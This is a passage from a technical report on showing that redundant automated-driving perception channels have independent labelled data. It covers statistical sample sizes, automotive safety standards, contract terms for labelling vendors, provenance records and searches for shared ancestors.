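Suppose a developer wants to show that an error rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1%, the probability of finding no errors in N independent items would be 0.999ᴺ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 items, so 3,000 items without an error support the claim with 95% confidence. The general rule used by Gottschalk and colleagues is

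**N ≥ −ln(α) / p,**

where p is the error rate to rule out and α is one minus the confidence level. For 95% confidence, −ln(α) is about 3. If the sample contains one error, the developer needs about 4,700 items to support the same claim.

A developer could use this rule to audit test labels. If 3,000 labels all match an independent reference, errors that the reference can reveal probably affect less than 0.1% of items. Those errors could then hide joint failures on at most 0.1% of items, which is still more than twice the 0.04% measured with the faulty test in the earlier example. Reducing the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 matching labels.

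Rare groups need their own samples. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 3,000 pedestrians would contain about three wheelchair users, with a 5% chance of containing none. Showing that a channel misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users would take about 300 of them without a single miss. A random sample would need about 300,000 pedestrians to include that many, so it would be cheaper to seek out wheelchair users or stage recordings.

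These numbers assume that items are independent, but successive frames are not. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that low sun or a gust of rain can cause errors in several consecutive measurements. Weather also changes the error rate over minutes or hours. Three thousand frames from a few drives may therefore provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate encounters.

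Berk and colleagues also warn that 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the system is safe. Suppose 20 of 100 systems submitted for testing meet their safety target, and the test passes half of those 20 and 5% of the other 80. It then passes 10 systems that meet the target and 4 that do not, so nearly 30% of the systems that pass are not safe enough.

Gottschalk and colleagues' finding that proving a low error correlation takes about as much data as a direct test follows from the best case, in which the true ρ is zero. An estimate of ρ from N items then has a standard error of about 1/√N, so its 95% margin is 1.96/√N. For redundancy to give nearly its full benefit, ρ must be no larger than each channel's own error rate, which is the square root of the target joint failure rate. Setting the margin equal to this value gives

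**N ≈ 1.96² / target = 3.84 / target.**

The paper gives 2.706 instead of 3.84, which is the value for 90% confidence, but this makes little difference to its conclusion:

| Target joint failure rate | Each channel's error rate | Items to test joint failures directly | Items to show low correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 300 million | 384 million |

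The two numbers are similar because both tests count the same rare events. Whatever the target, a sample large enough to show low correlation would contain only about four joint failures if the channels were independent. With so few events, the standard error formula is only a rough guide.

At such low target failure rates, even a very rare error in the test labels matters. If the target is one joint failure in 100 million items, a shared guideline error affecting one item in 10 million would cause ten times as many joint failures as the target allows. Testing against labels with the same error would reveal none of these failures, and a random audit would need to check about 30 million labels to have a 95% chance of including an affected item.

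## What can safety standards require of a labelling supplier?

Testing cannot rule out very rare label errors, so a developer also needs to know how its labelling companies work. Car makers buy many safety-related parts from other firms, and ISO 26262 has rules for dividing safety work with them. A developer could learn a lot about each labelling company by applying those rules, but might not learn what two companies have in common, because each agreement under the rules covers one customer and one supplier.

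### How ISO 26262 divides work between companies

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* covers distributed development, in which a customer and its suppliers share the work on a safety-related system. ISO (2018) divides the subject into five stages:

1. **Selection.** The customer checks whether the supplier can work to the required safety level, for example by looking at its quality management and earlier projects.
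2. **Planning.** The two companies sign a development interface agreement. It names the people responsible for safety on each side, assigns the activities and lists the documents to exchange.
3. **Execution.** The supplier reports safety problems that arise in its own work or in that of its subcontractors.
4. **Assessment.** An assessor examines the evidence for functional safety, which may involve visiting the supplier.
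5. **Production and use.** The companies agree who will monitor safety after development and who will report problems.

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, presents the agreement as the main planning tool in its slides. BSI, the British standards body, lists an example agreement among the annexes in the draft of Part 8. That annex is informative, so companies can write their own version.

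### Is a labelling company a safety supplier?

The car industry already calls annotation companies "suppliers". Saeeda and colleagues classify the annotation company in their interviews as Tier 2, the same level as firms that make components for larger suppliers. The labels this company produces help determine what a detector will miss.

However, a labelling company does not supply any part of the vehicle, and its annotators may only be applying rules the customer wrote. Companies do not usually sign a development interface agreement when the customer keeps all responsibility for safety. Whether Part 8 applies therefore depends largely on what the customer asks the labelling company to do.

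A labelling company that only applies a finished guideline is arguably an ordinary service provider. But some revise the guideline, choose the drafting model and hire subcontractors. Each of these decisions can put a systematic label error into a channel, so there is a good case for treating at least this part of the work as distributed development.

A developer that treats labelling as an ordinary service keeps all the safety duties but may get little information from the vendor. The contract probably measures accuracy against the guideline. If the guideline has no rule for wheelchair users, a vendor that leaves them all unlabelled would still meet the contract. Unless the contract adds further duties, the vendor does not have to report the gap, name its subcontractors or allow an audit.

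Part 8's rules on confidence in software tools provide another way to examine drafting models. Under these rules, a developer considers whether a tool could introduce an error and how likely someone is to notice it. A drafting model can introduce errors, and given the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a developer could not simply assume that reviewers will find them.

None of these requirements compares one vendor with another. Suppose a car maker buys its camera channel from one supplier and its lidar channel from a second, and the suppliers hire different labelling companies that both pass the work to the same subcontractor. Every agreement in the chain could be in order, yet only the car maker can notice the shared subcontractor, and only if it receives both lists of subcontractors. Its reason to ask for them comes from the dependent failure analysis in Part 9 of the standard, not from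 Part 8.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a dataset

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a separate clause on data. Its introduction explains that detailed process requirements are not possible because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Developers must instead build a safety argument for their own project.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, lists the specification's binding requirements and applies them to a traffic-sign detector. A developer must define a life cycle for its datasets, covering creation, checking and maintenance. It must analyse what could be wrong with a dataset, why, and whether this could violate a safety requirement. It then writes dataset requirements with countermeasures and traces each one to a safety requirement for the AI system.

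In the example, the detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Hawkins derives five data requirements. The last column of the table below adds what two channels could share even if both met the requirement.

| Data requirement | How the example meets it | What two channels could share |
|---|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's camera | A comparable camera with the same resolution | The recordings |
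| Only signs used on UK roads | Staff remove irrelevant signs from German images | Signs removed by mistake |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained annotators and random checks | The box rule and the training course |
| Equal numbers of each sign | Rare wildlife signs merged into one class, surplus speed-limit signs left out | The merged class |
| Every realistic combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Synthetic fog, glare and rain | The image generator |

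The vehicle in this example has several parallel processing channels, but the data requirements concern only one machine-learning component. Hawkins asks for some independence in testing by having people outside the development team create the final verification dataset. This should prevent developers from adjusting the test to suit their model. But if the outsiders follow the same box rule, they will repeat any error in it.

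ISO/PAS 8800 also lists independence among nine safety properties of datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that this means preventing information from leaking between datasets, for example by not splitting consecutive video frames between the training and test sets. Two channels could therefore share all their training data and still satisfy this property, as long as the test data are separate.

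A developer could extend the safety analysis to cover this gap. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method in which engineers use guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to think of possible defects. With "no", for example, they might notice that recordings of pedestrians at night are missing. If the developer added "same" to the list, engineers would also ask whether two channels share a guideline, drafting model or subcontractor.

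### Labelling, process and aviation standards

The most detailed standard on labelling is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML) — Part 4* (2024), known as ISO/IEC 5259-4. It applies to any industry, and its introduction describes the market for labelling services as mature enough to need international standards. One clause covers the labelling specification, participants' roles, tools, task assignment, process control, quality checks and revision. These topics would make a useful checklist for a contract with one vendor, but none of the clause's headings concerns keeping two labelled datasets separate.

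Automotive SPICE 4.0, which the German car industry association VDA published in 2023, is a model for assessing how well suppliers run their development processes. It includes a process for managing machine-learning data, with practices for collecting and processing data and assuring its quality. It also requires developers to keep test data out of training. Car makers often ask suppliers for Automotive SPICE ratings, so suppliers may have a stronger commercial reason to follow these practices than to follow general guidance on labelling.

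UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, comes closer to what redundant channels need. A developer must argue that its training and test data are adequate and, if the safety case relies on redundancy, consider common-cause failures, which can include those caused by shared labels. However, the standard lets the developer choose much of the evidence, so it does not prescribe separate guidelines or vendors.

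In aviation, SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, so any description of its requirements is provisional. The draft covers data quality and the separation of training data from test data. An existing aviation guideline, ARP4754, has a more relevant idea called item development independence, which means that two items are developed differently enough to make a common development error unlikely. Developers could apply this idea to two sets of labels, although ARP4754 was written for conventional hardware and software.

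| Document | Quality of one dataset | Independence between two channels' datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only indirectly | Indirectly, through Part 9, if the safety case relies on independent channels |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | No, only between datasets such as training and test |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Yes | No |
| Automotive SPICE 4.0 | Yes | No, only between training and test data |
| UL 4600 | Yes, by argument | Yes, by argument, if the safety case relies on redundancy |
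| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Yes | Apparently only between training and test data |

A vendor could satisfy the documents most relevant to labelling without disclosing anything about its overlap with another vendor. A developer who needs that information has to ask for it in the contract.

### How developers manage annotation rules

*RE for AI in Practice*, by Saeeda and colleagues, reports 19 interviews with 20 people in the driving industry and research, held between September 2024 and February 2025. The companies said they combine standards such as ISO/IEC 5259 and ISO 26262 with their own rules, and keep guidelines under version control. But the interviews revealed five main difficulties: rare cases, ambiguous rules, changing rules, inconsistent rules and a lack of resources. Gaps in the coverage of rare cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

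One researcher described the definition of annotation requirements as "mostly an ad hoc process". An interviewee at another company said that staff could not tell which version of the annotations had caused which problem, and that version conflicts had destroyed 15% of its annotations of three-dimensional laser points. A developer in that position might know that both channels contain an error but be unable to find out whether a shared rule caused it.

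One quality expert reported that, to save money, a team had also cut its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. If a batch contains five wheelchair users with missing labels, a random 10% check has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% check has a 23% chance. The checker would still have to recognise the missing label as an error.

The interviewees recommended templates, shared terminology and closer agreement between annotators. These would probably improve each dataset, but using one template for two channels could give both the same gaps. A developer can standardise the form of the guidelines, such as version numbers and fields for hard cases, and have different people write the rules for each channel.

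### A template for annotation requirements

Several of the same researchers turned these findings into a template. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents. The first is a negotiation card that the customer and the annotation company complete before work starts. It has six fields:

- the purpose of the system and the model
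- the operating conditions and the sampling plan
- ethical and legal limits
- tools, classes and delivery format
- quality checks and feedback
- ownership, versions and distribution of the guideline

The second document lists each annotation rule separately, with the situation that triggers it, what the annotator must do, the reason, a test of whether the label is right, and a picture.

The worked example is an emergency braking system. Annotators must label wheelchair users as riders and add a wheelchair attribute, because wheelchair users usually move more slowly than other riders. The sampling plan requires at least 10% wheelchair users, and the customer accepts a batch only if annotators have found more than 99% of road users.

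These two terms work much better together than separately. If only one road user in 1,000 were in a wheelchair, a vendor could miss every wheelchair user and still find 99.9% of road users. If wheelchair users made up 10% instead, missing them all would lower the figure to 90%, and the batch would fail. This works only if the checkers' own labels include wheelchair users. Reaching 10% would also mean including them about 100 times as often as they appear on the road in this example.

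The example also shows that a careful guideline can leave something out. It defines a pedestrian as a person on foot who is walking, running or standing, and a rider as a person on a small vehicle. A person lying in the road after a fall fits neither definition. Annotators must flag ambiguous frames, so one might raise the question, but two vendors using this card would start with the same gap.

Peng and colleagues compared the template with the 18 types of annotation error from the earlier interviews and judged that it addresses at least one cause of every type. The card covers 29 of the 44 causes they had identified, and the individual rules cover 18. They made this comparison only on paper and acknowledge that, because they designed the template, the result may reflect their bias. They have had positive informal feedback from industry but have not yet measured whether the template reduces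 errors. The template's stated aim is a "single source of truth", which is sensible for one dataset but does not help to keep two datasets separate.

### A model agreement for two vendors

A developer that buys camera labels from one vendor and lidar labels from another could sign the following agreement with each. The time limits and the threshold of 50 people are suggestions.

| Subject | The vendor | The developer |
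|---|---|---|
| Guideline ownership | Follows the numbered version it receives and changes no rule without approval | Appoints a different owner and writer for each vendor's guideline |
| Guideline changes | Records the version used for every batch and retrains annotators after major changes | Tells both owners about any known error and has each write a correction |
| Missing rules | Flags road users whom no rule covers, such as a person in a wheelchair | Answers within five working days |
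| Subcontractors | Names every firm that labels, checks or trains, and gives 30 days' notice of changes | Compares the two vendors' lists |
| Drafting models | States the model and version used for each batch, and what it knows of the training data | Avoids using the same model for both channels |
| Staff | Assigns no trainer or checker to both channels, and gives an auditor scrambled worker identifiers for teams under 50 | Has the auditor compare the teams and asks for changes where they overlap |
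| Systematic errors | Warns every customer whose labels may be affected within five working days of confirming the error | Checks the other channel for the same error |
| Audits | Opens its training material, tool records and worker lists to the auditor, and requires subcontractors to do the same | Pays for the audit and receives only findings about its own project |

Corrections should be shared even between labelling vendors that are kept independent. If the camera vendor discovers that its guideline omits wheelchair users, the developer should check the lidar guideline for the same omission. If each guideline's owner then writes the new rule separately, a mistake in one version is less likely to be copied into the other.

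The staff rule covers trainers and checkers in all teams because a single trainer or checker can influence many labels. Comparing individual annotators matters mainly in small teams, as the earlier calculation for shared workers showed. Banning shared workers altogether could leave too few specialists to label difficult lidar objects, with little benefit elsewhere.

### Confidentiality and cost

Reporting errors to every affected customer will probably be the hardest term for a vendor to accept, because vendors owe their customers confidentiality. How much a vendor can disclose depends on where the error began. If its own drafting model misses wheelchair users, it can warn every customer whose labels the model drafted, without naming any of them. If the error comes from one customer's guideline, the vendor may not be free to describe that guideline to others. But it has the others' guidelines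 too, so it can tell those customers if their own guidelines do not cover wheelchair users. Contracts would need to permit such warnings explicitly.

Cybersecurity rules offer a precedent for limiting what the vendor hands over. A VDA position paper on the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 lists the documents that customers and suppliers should provide. Suppliers deliver a short version of some documents and keep the full version at their site for inspection. A labelling vendor could likewise deliver a summary of its workforce and let an auditor inspect the worker lists on its premises. The paper also includes a separate cybersecurity interface agreement, so an additional agreement on data would be a familiar kind of arrangement for car suppliers.

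There is little public evidence on what such terms would cost. One data scientist told Saeeda and colleagues that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. If that ratio is typical, an agreement that raises the price of labelling by 6% would recover its cost by preventing rework on 2% of the labels. This calculation relies on one person's estimate and leaves out the developer's own work and any benefit to safety.

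The terms also differ in cost. Recording the guideline version and the drafting model for every batch should be cheap if the vendor's software can do it automatically. A second guideline needs expert writers, and auditing subcontractors in several countries could be expensive. A small developer may also lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor. The developer could start with version records, disclosure of drafting models and warnings about systematic errors, then pay for audits only where a small team labels a rare object.

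### What the EU AI Act adds

The experts interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues recommended aligning annotation requirements with the EU AI Act. Article 10 of the Act covers labelling and other data preparation for high-risk AI systems. It requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

However, these duties do not apply directly to AI safety components in cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules, because Article 2 excludes such products from most of the Act. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules on these components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including those on data.

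The recently changed deadlines do not alter this. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk duties. The later date is for AI in regulated products, but it does not by itself extend Article 10 to cars. Car makers would have to meet comparable data duties only once new vehicle rules contain them, and the Act sets no date for that. Even if the Commission copied Article 10 word for word into those rules, they would govern the quality of datasets but would not require separate ones for two redundant channels.

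## Which records can support a claim that two channels have independent data?

A contract can entitle a developer to records from two labelling vendors. Those records support a claim of independence only once someone has compared them and looked for anything that influenced both channels' data, such as a guideline, a trainer or a drafting model.

### What a provenance record must hold

Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) describes provenance data as a history of who created, changed or used the data, when and how, including the rules and algorithms they applied. This history helps a developer trace an error within one dataset, but to find a cause of error that two datasets share, the developer also needs to know where the rules, tools and models came from.

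| Field | What to record | What a comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recording drive | Vehicle, sensors, calibration, route, date and time | The same streets or calibration error |
| Selection rule | The search or model that chose recordings, and what it discarded | Road users missing from both datasets |
| Guideline | Version, writers, and any document they copied from | The same missing or wrong rule |
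| Annotators and reviewers | A code for each person, and the training course they took | The same people or the same taught habit |
| Subcontractor | Every firm that labelled, checked or trained | One workforce behind two vendors |
| Tool | Software, version and default settings | The same box convention or software bug |
| Drafting model | Exact version, starting weights and training data | The same overlooked objects |
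| Later changes | Corrections, deletions and relabelling, with dates | One cleaning program that altered both datasets |

Most of these entries apply to a whole batch, so each label can refer to them by batch number. Annotator codes, reviewer codes and corrections vary from label to label and need to be recorded for each one.

Names also have to match across vendors, because one vendor may call a drafting model "AutoBox 2" while another calls the same model "prelabel-v5". Checksums can help identify such matches. A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, so identical files get the same code whatever their names. But changing a single comma in a guideline changes its checksum, so the record should also state which earlier document each version came from.

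### Tracing both channels back to shared ancestors

The developer can treat each channel's data history as a family tree and look for common ancestors:

1. List everything that went directly into each finished network, including recordings, labels and starting weights.
2. List what each of those items came from, and continue until the records run out. Draw an arrow from each item to its sources.
3. Merge entries that describe the same thing under different names.
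4. List every item that both channels lead back to.
5. Write down the failure that each shared item could cause in both channels.
6. Mark each one as removed, tested for or accepted, and keep the evidence.

In the running example, suppose one fleet recorded the camera channel's data in Boston and another recorded the lidar channel's data in Phoenix. Two vendors labelled the recordings, but both followed guideline 4 and corrected draft labels from the same model.

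| Item | What it came from |
|---|---|
| Camera network | Boston recordings, vendor A's labels |
| Lidar network | Phoenix recordings, vendor B's labels |
| Vendor A's labels | Boston recordings, guideline 4, drafting model |
| Vendor B's labels | Phoenix recordings, guideline 4, drafting model |
| Drafting model | Older recordings and their labels |
| Older labels | Older recordings, guideline 3 |
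| Guideline 4 | Guideline 3, ODD document |

Someone who compared only the two vendors' own records would find two shared ancestors, guideline 4 and the drafting model. Following the arrows further back adds four more: the older recordings, the older labels, guideline 3 and the ODD document. The developer might deal with them as follows:

| Shared ancestor | Failure it could cause in both channels | Decision |
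|---|---|---|
| Guideline 4 | Annotators draw no boxes around wheelchair users | Removed: a different writer produces a lidar guideline, and vendor B relabels its data |
| Drafting model | Partly hidden pedestrians stay unlabelled | Tested for: annotators label a sample without seeing drafts |
| Older recordings | The model drafts few boxes at night because it saw few night drives | Tested for: the sample includes enough night scenes |
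| Older labels | The model copies boxes that are too small | Tested for: staff compare drafts with a vehicle of known size |
| Guideline 3 | The drafting model has learned its gaps | Tested for: staged recordings show wheelchair users |
| ODD document | Nobody looks for people lying in the road | Accepted: a named person reviews the decision before the next release |

The developer should mark an item as "tested for" only if the test passed. If it failed, the developer still has to fix the problem or justify accepting it.

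The developer should redraw the graph after each removal. Even if nothing in the new lidar guideline comes from guideline 3, guideline 3 still affects both channels through the drafting model. If guideline 3 also omitted wheelchair users, the model would draft no boxes for them, and vendor B's reviewers would have to add every one by hand.

The test set needs its own graph. If its labels also trace back to guideline 4, the developer can't use them to test for that guideline's errors.

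### Using a failure table to find what could go wrong

The failures in step 5 can be hard to think of, so an existing checklist can help. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list how each step of a process could go wrong, what would follow and how to prevent it. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies this method to machine learning. The work comes from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, and includes a pre-filled table covering 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model.

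The table concerns one model at a time, but many of its failures have an obvious equivalent for two channels:

| Step | Failure in the ML FMEA | Possible result if both channels share the step |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | The request is incomplete | Nobody records wheelchair users for either channel |
| Collect data | Collection is late, so the season has changed | Neither channel learns from snow |
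| Ingest data | Camera and lidar clocks disagree | Boxes are out of place in both datasets |
| Preprocess data | Software handles missing values badly | Both datasets lose the same kinds of frame |
| Validate model | The test set depends on other data | The test repeats the channels' errors |

The 11 steps do not include labelling. The closest entry is a remark about cleaning noisy labels during preprocessing, so a developer would have to add rows for guidelines, annotators and drafting models. The method's guide words also apply to these rows. "Missing" could mean a rule that nobody wrote, "incorrect" a wrong definition, and "too little" a guideline with too few pictures.

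An FMEA ranks failures by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Suppose engineers rate a missing guideline rule 10 for severity and 3 for frequency. They give it only 3 for difficulty of detection because they expect the second channel to expose the mistake, so the product is 90. If the second channel's labels follow the same guideline, a detection rating of 9 would be more realistic and would raise the product to 270.

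Some of the suggested remedies could create shared ancestors. Schmitt and colleagues recommend comparing camera and lidar data to find faulty recordings, which is sensible for each dataset. But if software discards every recording in which the sensors disagree, both channels lose the pedestrians that only one sensor detected. Schmitt and colleagues also suggest replaying recordings through a large offline model to find anomalies. If the developer used one such model for both datasets, that model would also belong in the graph.

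The paper does not yet demonstrate that the method prevents failures. Its authors leave a worked proof of concept to future work.

### Which formats can hold these records

A developer could keep the records in a spreadsheet, but a standard format makes it easier for software to search two vendors' files for common entries. Three open formats cover parts of the job:

| Format | What it can hold | What a developer would still need to require |
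|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | Links from datasets, files and single labels to their sources, processes, people and software | Guideline versions, and codes that match across vendors |
| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile | A description of how the data was prepared, and its licences | Links to the guideline, annotators and drafting model |
| CycloneDX | Links from a model to its training data and base model, and the people responsible for the data | Links to the guideline, and the people who labelled the data |

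The Croissant format, from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, fits the shared-ancestor method best. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends PROV-O, a web standard that describes data histories in terms of things, activities and the people or software responsible. One example links each label to a code for its annotator, and another names the program that generated a set of labels. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, a Croissant extension also covers labelling processes.

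For datasets that keep growing, the Croissant specification advises against changing the version number just because new data has arrived. Two networks trained on "version 2.0" a month apart may therefore have learned from different recordings. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by freezing a copy of the dataset for each training run and recording its checksums.

SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing software components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how contributors added 36 fields for AI and datasets to SPDX. However, the conformance rules in SPDX's *Dataset* profile require only two entries for each dataset: its declared licence and the licence a reviewer concluded applies, so a dataset could satisfy them without any information about its labels.

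CycloneDX may be more useful for tracing a drafting model. One CycloneDX example links a speech model to its training dataset and its base model to separate records. The format's data-governance entry lists owners, stewards and custodians, according to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.DataGovernance*. These people are responsible for the data but may never have labelled any of it.

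### How gaps in the records hide shared causes

About 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons (2026), but they may not record provenance, which the format recommends but does not require. The required fields cover basic details such as a name, description, licence, creator and publication date. There seems to be no published audit of how often driving datasets record their guideline version or drafting model, but the version conflicts that interviewees described to Saeeda and colleagues give reason to doubt that they do so consistently.

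Gaps matter more when comparing two records than when reading one, because a shared ancestor is visible only if both records list it. Suppose each record has an 80% chance of listing any given ancestor, independently of the other record. The chance that both list it is 0.8² = 64%, so the chance of finding all six shared ancestors in the example is 0.64⁶, or about 7%. Even if each record is 95% complete, that chance is only about 54%. An empty field should therefore count as a possible shared ancestor until the vendor fills it in.

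Software could fill in many fields automatically. ODI, a British data institute, lists the annotation-software companies Encord and HumanSignal among Croissant's new adopters. Their tools could record the guideline version and the model that drafted the label whenever someone saves one, which would leave vendors less to enter by hand.

Completed fields can also be wrong. A vendor might enter guideline 4 when some annotators were still using guideline 3. *TAIBOM* (2025) argues that existing formats give limited guarantees of trust, and proposes attestations that let others verify where data and models came from. An attestation can make a record harder to alter unnoticed, but it probably won't reveal that the vendor was mistaken about what its annotators did.

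### Searching for duplicates

A developer can check the records against the data. If two datasets came from separate drives according to their records but contain the same recording, at least one record is incomplete.

Comparing checksums finds exact copies quickly but misses a recording that someone has cropped or compressed again. Software has to compare the content to find those copies. Japan AISI describes a general method that compares several attributes to decide whether two records refer to the same thing, and may express the match as a score. For driving data, the attributes could include place, time, sensor type and image appearance.

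Comparing whole scenes before individual frames greatly reduces the number of comparisons. Two datasets of 40,000 frames each have 1.6 billion possible pairs of frames, but only a million pairs of scenes if each dataset contains 1,000 scenes. The developer should also test the search on datasets known to share some recordings, such as nuScenes and OpenLane-V2. A search that misses those matches would not be reliable on the developer's own data.

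The developer could check for a shared drafting model that the records omit by sending both vendors the same small batch of images and counting the boxes whose edges match exactly. If annotators who draw a box from scratch place each of its four edges at random on one of five neighbouring pixels, two annotators would have a (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, chance of drawing identical boxes. Among 1,000 objects, one or two identical boxes would therefore be unsurprising, while 300 would strongly suggest that both vendors had started from the same drafts.

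Finding no duplicates rules out less. Two datasets can have completely different images and labels that follow the same faulty rule.

### What a graph without shared ancestors leaves open

A shared ancestor is evidence that two channels may fail together, but some are harmless. For example, two fleets could use the same camera model without the camera causing any missed pedestrians.

Records that show no common source do not prove that two channels have independent data. People who write guidelines may copy rules from a former employer or a public dataset without recording it. Comparing the two sets of guidelines could find copied sentences, but not reworded rules. Both datasets also record the same world, so they can share difficulties, such as pedestrians in dark clothes being hard to see at night. No provenance record would have listed the geometrical mistake that caused most of the shared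 failures in the 2026 replication of the Knight–Leveson experiment.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence. The paper is about software security, where one AI model writes code and another checks it for flaws. Ghanem distinguishes six things that two models can share, including training data, starting weights and tools. Choosing another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the starting weights, but the vendors' training data usually overlap. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that the models made broadly the same coding errors.

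Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so its claim that vendor names are poor predictors of joint failures is still a hypothesis. By Ghanem's own test, the claim would be wrong if vendor identity explained most of the differences between pairs of models. His examples are models, not labelling companies, but two labelling companies can use the same drafting model, so the claim seems to apply to them too.

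Ghanem therefore wants developers to measure joint failures, and to repeat the measurement whenever a model, vendor or fine-tuning changes. For two driving channels, developers should probably also retest and update the graph when there is a new drafting model or guideline. His measure is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected under independence. Independence therefore gives a ratio of 1, whereas it gives an error correlation ρ of 0. In the first wheelchair example, where both channels miss every wheelchair user and ρ is about 0.1, the ratio is about 11.

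He also recommends reporting the ratio separately for each type of failure. Separate ratios can hide the dependence, as with the easy and hard inputs in the Eckhardt–Lee example. Here the ratio is 1 both for wheelchair users and for all other pedestrians, so the developer should also report the share of each group that both channels miss.
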